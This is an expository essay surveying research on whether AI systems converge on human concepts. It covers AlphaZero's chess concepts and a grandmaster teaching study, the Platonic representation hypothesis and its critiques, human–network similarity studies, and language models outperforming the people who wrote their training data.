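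The runs agreed less about which moves to play. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that strong players now consider about equally good: a pawn move that was long the standard choice, and the Berlin defence, which develops a knight. Of the four runs the researchers compared, after a million steps, two networks gave the Berlin defence probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave the pawn move 89% and 86%. These preferences formed early in training. When two moves are almost equally good, small differences at the start can apparently determine which one a system adopts, much as we would expect from the argument about reinforcement learning.

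Human players considered the Berlin defence slightly inferior for many years, until Kramnik championed it at the highest level. In one run, AlphaZero adopted it after about 100,000 steps, a tenth of the way through training.

AlphaZero and people differ more in how their first moves changed over time. The researchers measured variety in bits, with 20 equally likely first moves giving log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. AlphaZero started at this value because an untrained network does not favor any move. After a million training steps, the average across runs had fallen to 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human play became more varied. Recorded games from before 1800 nearly all begin by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and their variety is only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, top-level play had reached 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four equally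 likely moves.

So AlphaZero narrowed its options while human players widened theirs. This may be weak evidence about how the two kinds of learner differ. The database contains only 135 games from before 1800, mostly by relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its time as a complete beginner. Its training also adds random variation to encourage exploration, which keeps some probability on moves it would otherwise drop. A fairer comparison might be with one child learning the game, who starts by moving pieces almost at random.

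For the first 25,000 steps of a training run, the network gave all first moves roughly equal probability. It then abruptly adopted the standard openings over about 30,000 steps, and the combined probability it gave the four most popular replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%. This happened soon after the network had learned the value of material, and the researchers think a basic grasp of material and mobility allowed it to recognise a good opening.

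AlphaZero is probably the best evidence for convergence from any single system. Harwood's objection still applies to part of it, because AlphaZero and human players share the same board, rules and goal, and the rules make it very hard to play well without some notion of what a queen is worth. But their concepts matched even though they are quite different learners, which supports the claim that such learners will find the same concepts in a shared task. It is much weaker evidence about a system whose goals or senses differ from ours.

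### Looking for concepts that people lack

A single surprising move, such as AlphaGo's move 37, shows little about the knowledge behind it. The move could have come mostly from calculation, and a player can't learn from it when the same idea would work again. People have learned from chess engines mostly in a similarly piecemeal way, by checking an engine's preferred move in a given position or looking for patterns in AlphaZero's games.

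Schut and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal version 2025) tried to extract reusable ideas directly from the network. They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. The network had probably learned how to handle these positions late in training, after the basics.

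For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen and a line it had rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the space of representations that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's representation of the position after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is its representation after t moves of the rejected line. If AlphaZero chose its line because it made the pieces more active, a direction that measured activity would score higher at every step of that line than at the same step of the rejected one. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Among the directions that satisfied the conditions, they chose one that used as few of the network's numbers as possible, since a concept should leave out irrelevant detail.

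The researchers made the conditions stricter by adding rejected lines that split off from the chosen one later. They also ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between those might have been arbitrary. But each layer they searched has 16,384 dimensions, so many directions will satisfy a limited set of conditions by accident. Others will represent only the position they came from, or a concept that every strong player knows. The researchers therefore needed ways to throw out most of their candidates.

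### The two filters

The first filter, the teaching test with a student network, eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For each candidate, the researchers found other positions in which the same direction separated the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, the latest that chose the teacher's move in fewer than 20% of those positions. It could therefore play chess but presumably had not learned this concept.

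The student quickly learned the concepts that survived. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. But the control experiments make this result harder to interpret. A student trained on one concept's positions improved more on random positions from AlphaZero's games than a student trained on random positions did. The selected positions must therefore have been good training material in general, in addition to whatever the student learned from them about that concept.

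The second filter tested novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in each set of resulting representations. They treat this count, called the rank, as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts.

| | AlphaZero's games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 728 | 730 |
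| Layer 19 | 8,269 | 7,857 |
| Layer 23 | 6,771 | 6,544 |

AlphaZero's games occupied about 5% more directions at layer 19 and about 3% more at layer 23. The inputs don't show this difference, so it doesn't come simply from more varied piece positions. At two layers in between, the numbers of directions were almost identical (64 against 64, and 88 against 86). The researchers looked for new concepts only in layers 19 and 23.

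To score a single concept, they tried to rebuild its direction v from the main directions of each set of games:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

Both errors are squared distances between v and the best reconstruction. A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they allowed in the reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the teaching test and about 175 would pass both filters.

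The ranks and the novelty score are both computed from AlphaZero's representations of positions, and "human" means only that the positions came from human games, so neither measures what human players know. The comparison can show that AlphaZero's games produce representations in its network that grandmasters' games don't. But grandmasters know many ideas that they rarely play, because the ideas are risky or because opponents avoid the positions where they work, and such an idea could be scored as novel. A grandmaster might also reach a familiar-looking position for reasons that AlphaZero's network can't represent, and the rank wouldn't reflect those reasons.

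The novelty score is also biased, because the candidate directions came from AlphaZero's own games. Those games should describe the directions somewhat better than human games do, even if the ideas were old, so it is not very surprising that nearly three quarters of the directions passed. The ranks have a similar weakness, because the network trained on games like AlphaZero's and may simply represent such positions in finer detail.

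### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where White has to develop a bishop. The grandmaster who tried this puzzle put the bishop on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts it on g5, where Black can attack it at once by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

White has spent an extra move, but Black's pawn now stands on h6, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. A human player who sacrifices a queen normally attacks immediately, but AlphaZero goes on developing its pieces and relies on the long-term weakness of Black's king. White is better after the sacrifice, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

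Strong players are familiar with every part of this plan, including provoking weaknesses and sacrificing the queen. According to Schut and colleagues, the combination was new, and so was the way it overrode ordinary principles about material. This would place the idea in the first of the four grades of AI-only knowledge, new combinations of human concepts.

It is less clear that the researchers had found a single concept. Another puzzle for the same direction v begins with a quiet queen move and leads to White offering the pawn in front of its king. Both plans slowly prepare an unconventional sacrifice, but Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common for AlphaZero. Their graph linking the new concepts to labelled ones connects this one to Stockfish's score for space, which hints at its meaning but doesn't give players anything they could use during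 a game.

### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters who studied the surviving concepts were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, attempting four puzzles per concept before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and about four new ones afterwards. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
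|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

(The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.)

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25% to 47%. The first grandmaster accounts for five of the eleven extra correct answers. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept in the bishop puzzle, the grandmaster went from none correct out of four to two.

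Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. A standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an average, so this would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But the reported standard error seems too small given the other results. If the number of puzzles solved rose by at least one for eight concepts, fell by at least one for two and did not change for three, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Chance alone would still be an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

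Even if the gain is real, it may come from a general feel for AlphaZero's style rather than from these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas, so a hint to do so should help them less than it would help weaker players. This is reasonable, but the first grandmaster's score of zero suggests that there was still something to notice about AlphaZero's style. The student network's general improvement also shows that positions chosen for one concept can teach other things. Testing each grandmaster on concepts they had not studied would help separate the two explanations, since a general feel for AlphaZero's style should improve those scores too.

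Marking the answers against AlphaZero's moves is also a problem because fully trained AlphaZero networks can disagree. In the Ruy Lopez, one network gave a reply a probability of 93%, while another gave the same reply 6%. A network from another training run might therefore have failed some of these puzzles. The researchers ignored lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, which should make such cases rarer but can't rule them out, because the ratings came from the same system as the moves.

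The grandmasters called some ideas "something new" and "not natural", and found several hard to spot even after they had seen the solution. In the second puzzle for the bishop concept, one of them explained what the quiet queen move achieved, including the enemy move it prevented and the pawn advance it prepared. This explanation is better evidence of understanding than a matching answer. It also suggests that a world-class player could learn the ideas fairly easily, from only a few examples and without a verbal explanation.

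Most people could not learn these concepts so easily. The participants rank in the top 0.004% of rated players, and the researchers chose them because they might be close enough to AlphaZero's level to follow its plans. Probably no human knew the concepts before these sessions, though the novelty score can't rule out that some player had already thought of them.

The selection of concepts matters as much as the selection of people. The student network had the same architecture as its teacher and had already been through part of the same training, so it could probably learn AlphaZero's concepts much more easily than a person could. The grandmasters never saw any concept that this student failed to learn. The study could therefore find new combinations of familiar ideas and new concepts that people can learn, but not knowledge that cannot be put in human terms.

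## Do larger models come to see the world alike, and as people do?

AlphaZero developed much the same concepts in both of its training runs, but both runs used the same architecture and learned the same game. Other researchers have compared dozens of networks that differ in design and training data, and some conclude that AI systems are converging on a single picture of the world. Models could converge on one another without coming to see the world as people do, and researchers test the two kinds of convergence with different experiments.

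### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text should represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve.

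Like natural abstraction, the hypothesis relies on pressures that apply to all capable learners. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, and that networks tend towards simple solutions.

They also give a proof for an idealised world made of separate events. Let P(a, b) be the probability that events a and b occur close together in time. In contrastive learning, a common training method, a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. The best possible network of this kind gives two observations the similarity

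K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

plus a constant. The fraction is how many times more often the events occur together than chance predicts, so two events that coincide eight times as often as chance have a similarity of log 8. Now suppose every event produces exactly one photograph and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. Photographs then occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do sentences. An image network and a text network must therefore arrive at the same similarities.

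Real photographs and sentences break this condition. Huh and colleagues note that words may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that a belief in freedom of speech is easy to write down but hard to photograph. They expect agreement to be limited by how much information the images and text share.

### Counting shared neighbours

Since two networks can carry the same content in quite different numbers, Huh and colleagues compare which items each network places close together. They give captioned pictures to a vision model and the captions alone to a language model. For each item i, they find the k pictures whose representations are nearest to it in the vision model, and the k captions nearest to it in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

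score = average over i of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

A score of 1 means the lists always match. With 1,000 items and a k of 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Each list would contain ten of the other 999 items, so an item on one list would have a 10/999 chance of being on the other, and the lists would share about 0.1 items on average.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another closely, while weak models varied more. They also compared vision models with language models from families such as BLOOM and LLaMA, using about a thousand pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar.

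The highest scores in this comparison were only about 0.16, meaning that the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. This is still about 16 times the chance level. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and full overlap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

### Who is near whom

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), of EPFL in Switzerland, challenged earlier measures of convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that larger models can score as more alike on these measures even if they have nothing in common.

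This happens partly because larger models represent each item with a longer list of numbers. Some measures, which the group calls global, compare all the similarities between items at once. The best known is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Two unrelated models get a positive CKA score by chance, and that score rises as the lists get longer relative to the number of items. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with 12 and 24 layers allow 288 comparisons, while models with 40 and 80 allow 3,200, so the larger pair has many more chances of a high score by luck.

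Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the score τ that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed. For measures with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

corrected score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where s is the original score. With invented figures, suppose a small pair of models scores 0.25 with a τ of 0.10, and a large pair scores 0.40 with a τ of 0.28. Both corrected scores are about 0.17, so the apparent convergence came entirely from size.

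The group applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the Wikipedia data. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between shared-neighbour scores and capability stayed near 0.85. The chance level for shared neighbours depends only on k and the number of items, so wide representations don't inflate it.

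Distances between items did not match across models, even for close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on how far apart they are. Two maps of a country could match in this way if both put the same villages around each town but differed in the distances between them and the shape of the coastline. The group describes this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that matched fully would also share their neighbours.

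Language models can have similar representations even before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, and concludes that learning makes models more different. But the two figures may reflect different kinds of agreement, because random networks preserve structure from their input, as the tests of sparse autoencoders suggested.

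### What happens with millions of pictures

The shared-neighbour result held up after the EPFL correction, but *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that it shows less than it seems to. With only 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the set contains one picture of a car and a few of other vehicles, both models will list the other vehicles as the car's neighbours because nothing closer is available. In a set of millions, the vision model might choose cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses captions about the same make of car.

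Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2, a vision model, with OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion weights. The chance levels in this table are the number of neighbours divided by the number of items.

| Items in the set | Neighbours counted | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00000007 |

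The scores on the larger set are still thousands of times the chance level. But Koepke and colleagues reply that beating chance is not enough to establish convergence, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Models of the same kind passed this harder test, with pairs of vision models and pairs of language models keeping scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large sets.

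When Koepke and colleagues always counted 1% of the items as neighbours, the score for vision and language models stayed level as the set grew. In a set of 15 million, 1% is 150,000 neighbours, enough to include most pictures of vehicles. The models seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Whether better language models matched the vision model more closely also depended on the level of detail. In a set of a million items, they no longer did so on each item's ten nearest neighbours, but they did on its nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia set. When they measured ability by scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models did not follow the older models' trend, which predicted the recent models' alignment worse than guessing the average would have. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer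 to plain text prediction.

Short captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so the researchers also used a language model to write captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions helped, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Another result fits less well with the idea that models share only broad categories. The researchers correlated the full ordering of distances in one model with the ordering in another. For the layout of whole categories, the correlation between vision and language models was 0.79, about 84% of the correlation between the two least similar vision models. For the ordering of pictures within a category, it was 77–85% of the correlation between vision models. By this measure, vision and language models agreed about as well on the details as on the categories, so the evidence for a loss of detail comes mainly from the neighbour counts.

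### Replies and counter-replies

The original authors do not appear to have published a formal reply. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), the Swiss group contacted them before publication, and Maria Brbić called their response "very constructive". Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, the senior author of the Platonic paper, for engaging openly with their disagreements.

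The disagreement between Isola and Alexei Efros is partly about what is worth studying. Efros co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave* and has advised three of the four original authors. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Isola says scientists look for universals, so he is more interested in cases where models converge than in cases where they don't. Efros thinks the differences reveal more. He points out that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained similar information by design, while much of what people see is hard to put into words.

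Other researchers have defended parts of the hypothesis. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models, including recent ones, on several sets of captions. Alignment correlated with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and at 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test, perhaps because arithmetic has little to do with what pictures contain.

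This is good evidence that poor captions hid some of the trend. It doesn't answer the objection about detail, because Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, again about 1% of the set. They found scores just above 0.3 between the best vision and language models, and about 0.5 between models of the same kind.

On the Wikipedia set, Herbst and colleagues also reproduced most of the agreement with only about 100 dimensions of the language models' representations, which had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions in total. The rest may encode grammar, tone and other things that pictures lack, so they don't necessarily contain anything unfamiliar to people.

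Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question the EPFL correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute the reversal to the search for the best layer, because the score that counts as chance rises as the representations become more varied. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, since the correction may itself have introduced the negative trend.

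Another defence rests on global agreement that doesn't involve distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and neighbour counts differ both in what they compare and in how much of the set they cover. According to Shi and colleagues, the study joins all the items by the shortest possible network of links and finds that models increasingly share those links. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the neighbour counts.

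Shi and colleagues argue that the fall in alignment on larger sets is at least partly an effect of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours among millions of items are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. Koepke and colleagues say much the same. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a loss of agreement at short distances counts against convergence. It does count against the original claim of a single shared representation, but models still agree a good deal about categories, and that agreement needs explaining.

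All these comparisons require access to a network's internals, so they mostly cover openly released models. The strongest commercial systems might behave differently.

### The odd one out

Researchers compare models with people by giving both the same judgements to make. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used 1.46 million answers from a task in which people see pictures of three objects and pick the one least like the others. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. For each network, the researchers found the two pictures with the most similar representations and counted the third as the network's choice.

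Random guessing would match people's answers a third of the time. Because people disagree with each other, even a perfect model of their typical choices would match only about 67%.

Networks that labelled photographs more accurately agreed with people hardly any more than the others did. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and agreement was 0.099, so accuracy accounted for about 1% of the variation in agreement. Size and architecture made almost no difference when the training method stayed the same. The training method and the data both made a substantial difference. Networks trained on pictures with text, or on larger and more varied collections of labelled pictures, agreed with people considerably more.

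Muttenthaler and colleagues also applied a single linear transformation to each network's representations, chosen to match human answers. This improved agreement with people on objects not used to choose the transformation, and on two other collections of human judgements. The networks therefore already held much of the information people use but weighted it differently. For example, a network might place a fire engine near a strawberry because both are red, even though its representations also record that only the fire engine is a vehicle. A probe could find the human concept in such a network even though the network's similarity judgements differ from people's.

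Animals and food were easy to recover from the representations, while objects connected with sport or royalty were hard, especially in networks trained only on ImageNet. A crown and a throne don't look much alike, and people group them because of their role in human life. This fits the earlier suggestion that machines will share our concepts of physical things more readily than concepts that depend on human society.

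Later work tried to make networks more human-like. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) used 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people and, in preliminary experiments, found a trade-off between matching human judgements and remaining useful for other tasks. The networks may have held useful information that people ignore when comparing objects. Judgements about 1,854 everyday objects may also have been too narrow a guide, so that fitting them closely damaged knowledge people do have. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, extends the effort to several levels of abstraction, from broad groupings to finer ones.

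### Where people and networks look

Two observers can give a picture the same label for different reasons. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared which parts of a picture people and networks rely on. The human data came mainly from an online game in which players marked the parts of nearly 200,000 photographs that would best help a partner recognise the object. For each of 84 networks, the researchers calculated how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the network's answer. They then compared the network's map of important pixels with the human map, on a scale where 100% means that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

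The most humanlike network, DenseNet121, scored only 38%. Beyond that point, networks became less humanlike as they became more accurate. ConvNext labelled 85.8% of test pictures correctly but scored 22%, the same as a network that labelled 63% correctly. People concentrated on animals' faces and the useful parts of tools, such as the blade of a spade, while networks relied more on the surroundings. The same trade-off appeared in a smaller set of maps and in an experiment where 199 people had about half a second to recognise partly hidden animals.

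The method partly explains the low scores. A pixel can affect a network's answer even if the network relies mainly on other parts of the picture, and players chose what would help a partner, which may differ from what they used themselves. A single average map, which mostly marked the centre of the picture regardless of its content, scored at least as well as half the networks. But all 84 networks were scored the same way, so the method less easily explains the decline among the most accurate ones.

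Networks can become more accurate without this decline. Fel and colleagues retrained four networks with an extra penalty for relying on different parts of the picture than people do. All four became more accurate and more human-like than versions trained only to label pictures. So some human-like strategies worked better than the ones ordinary training had found.

### Brains and Olah's curve

Huh and colleagues expect better networks to resemble brains too, because brains and machines face the same problem of extracting structure from the world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) spells this out for language models, predicting that larger models, and models trained on more tasks or on several kinds of data, will match brain recordings more closely.

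Vision research had already given this prediction mixed support. As networks improved in the early 2010s, they became better at predicting activity in the brain's visual areas. But in 2022, Fel and colleagues cited work in which recent large networks explained that activity worse than older, less accurate ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite similar findings and add that networks trained on more data make more human-like mistakes but don't necessarily match brain recordings better.

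These results roughly test Olah's guess that a network's concepts become clearer and more human until it reaches human level, then become alien. Agreement between networks and people about which image regions matter does rise with accuracy and then fall. By 2022 the best networks rivalled or beat people on the standard labelling test, so the fall came at about the stage Olah's guess predicts. But even at the peak the networks were far from human, and the retrained networks show that greater accuracy need not make a network less human. The odd-one-out results hardly change with accuracy.

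The studies also measure how closely networks resemble people, while Olah was talking about how easily people can understand a network's concepts. So the results count against a simple rule that greater ability makes vision networks more humanlike, but they don't show much about whether the networks' concepts become easier to understand. A network's training data and objective seem to affect its likeness to people more than its accuracy does.

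### How models can agree without agreeing with people

Two models could share all ten nearest neighbours for an item while a person's ten are entirely different. In the notation used earlier, the knowledge that two models share can include items from M−H. For example, every vision model might use a regularity of texture that no human has noticed, and their agreement would then make each model look more convincing.

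Huh and colleagues found that better vision models resembled one another more, while Muttenthaler and colleagues found that better vision models resembled people hardly any more than worse ones did. The two studies used different models and measures, so this isn't proof, but together they suggest that as vision models improve, they become more like one another without becoming much more like people.

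The gap between vision and language models supports the same point. Models of each kind agree well with one another and less well with models of the other kind. Where the two kinds conflict, people's sense of similarity can't closely match both, so models of at least one kind must agree strongly with one another but match people less well.

Shared training data could also make models resemble both each other and people, even if capable learners could see the world differently. Quanta Magazine notes that when stronger models trained on the same data become more alike, they may only be getting better at capturing that data's quirks. Comparing models trained on different datasets doesn't fully rule this out if people made all the datasets. Two networks trained on separate halves of the internet both still learn from photographers who center their subjects and writers who mention what they find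 notable.

*Reality and Practice* makes a related objection to the proof in the Platonic paper. The idealised networks converge on how often things occur together in the process that produced their data. That process includes human choices about what to photograph and describe, so the proof does not establish that the networks converge on a picture of reality itself. Huh and colleagues acknowledge another human influence, that developers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people.

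Their own study of colour shows why the explanations are hard to separate. Language models trained only on text arranged colours in roughly the order that people perceive them, and so did a representation built from how often colours occur together in photographs. The physical world may group colours this way, but the language models could also have learned the human arrangement from the text, which was written by people who had seen the colours.

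Models of how atoms interact provide a cleaner comparison because they learn from neither everyday photographs nor ordinary writing. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven such models, developed independently. Despite differences in their design and data, the models organised the surroundings of atoms in very similar ways and preserved familiar patterns from the periodic table. Habits of photography and prose can't explain that agreement, though chemists still chose the materials the models learned from.

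## Language models: can they know more than the people who wrote their training text?

The models of atoms learned from measurements, but a language model starts with human writing. If it knows something no person knows, it must have worked it out from that writing or learned it during the reinforcement learning that usually follows.

### Learning how people arrange concepts

Pretraining should raise coverage, the share of human knowledge that the model also has. An early test, *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023), compared 21 language models with WikiData, a public database that records facts as links between items, such as the link between France and its capital. Software can turn these links into a kind of map that places linked items close together, and the paper examined whether language models arrange the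 same words in a similar way.

They used 16,000 of 20,000 common English words to fit a simple mapping, essentially a rotation and a change of scale, from a model's representations to the WikiData map. They then applied it to the other 4,000 words. With the best model, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the correct item was among the 50 nearest for more than 60% of the test words, compared with 1.25% expected from guessing. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family.

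A neighbourhood of 50 words out of 4,000 is broad, so the models may have matched WikiData's rough groupings without matching the details, as vision and language models do with each other. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*, the title of the study's workshop version, is more accurate. The study compared finished models of different sizes, so it doesn't show when in training the arrangement appears. And because every word and link came from people, it could measure only how much of that human knowledge the models had captured.

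In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a more recent paper, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested both how a model arranges its concepts and whether it uses them. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found the direction in the model's representations that corresponds to the word "France" and replaced it with the one for "China". If the model stores a country as a single concept with many facts attached, as WikiData does, the same swap should change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent, and in this example it did.

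The researchers tried 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and number words. The model gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 76 cases (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best with countries and worst with number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept's direction was only weakly active, so the researchers may have been changing the wrong part of the representation. This is good evidence that a large language model has at least some human concepts in a reusable form, which the 2023 study could not show.

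### Beating every author by averaging

A model trained only on data that people produced could still do better at a task than the best of those people. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title as the term for this and demonstrates it with chess.

Researchers trained small networks on games from the website Lichess, written out as text. The networks were never given a board or the rules, and learned only to predict the next character in the record of a game. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500. The first two played at a rating of about 1,500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score roughly 95% against them, so the first network was far better than anyone it had learned from.

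The explanation is that different players make different mistakes. Suppose eleven judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

P = Σ C(11, i) × 0.7ⁱ × 0.3¹¹⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 6 to i = 11

Here C(11, i) is the number of ways to choose which i judges are right. The sum is about 0.92, so the majority is right about 92% of the time, although no judge is right more than 70% of the time. If all eleven always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70% of the time.

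A network that imitates the judges perfectly does not automatically get this benefit. If seven judges say yes and four say no, it says yes with probability 7/11. Its average score is therefore the average of the judges' scores, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it cannot beat the best judge. To give the majority's answer, the network has to choose its most probable output.

Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each option with the probability it predicted. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between the probabilities. Suppose a chess network gives a good move a probability of 40% and each of two blunders 30%. At a temperature of 0.1, the usual formula raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. The good move's probability rises to about 90%. Zhang and colleagues' two successful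 networks reached 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001, which is close to always playing the most probable move.

Lowering the temperature of the network trained on the weakest players raised its estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the explanation, because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and other weak players would not have blundered in the same way.

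The third network, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that the difference between a 1,500 player and a 2,000 player is not just random errors. Better players presumably have more weaknesses in common, and choosing the most common move does not correct a weakness that most of them share.

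Nothing in this process requires a new concept. The network improved by playing the moves that its weak players already chose more often than any other single move. If none of them would ever think of a certain sacrifice, voting will not produce it. Zhang and colleagues say that their result offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Transcendence therefore shows that a model can outperform each person it learned from, but this adds little or nothing to AI-only knowledge if H, human knowledge, includes everything that at least one human knows.

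### Knowledge spread across many writers

A language model's training text has millions of authors who know different things, so the model can learn more from them than a vote would reveal. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a made-up world of people, places and occupations. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts, had false beliefs about the rest, and wrote short paragraphs. The researchers then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs.

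When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. The correct answer can win with less than a majority, because it only needs more votes than any single wrong answer. For a typical fact, about 20 experts would give the correct answer, while the other 80 would split their votes among many different errors.

People often share misconceptions, so averaging everyone's views on a legal question would be a poor way to answer it. A model can do better if lawyers write about law more than other people do, because most of its training text on the subject will then come from people who know it. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model trained on the writing of two experts can beat both only if the expert more likely to write about a question also tends to answer it better. In their experiments, models reached high accuracy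 even when each expert knew a small fraction of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

Both of these routes lead to answers that somebody already had, but Abreu and colleagues also consider questions that none of the experts can answer. One expert might know which town a composer was born in, while another knows who governs that town. A model that learned both facts could combine them to answer who governs the composer's birthplace, which neither expert knows. Abreu and colleagues expect this to work when learning the separate facts and how to join them is simpler than memorising every combined answer.

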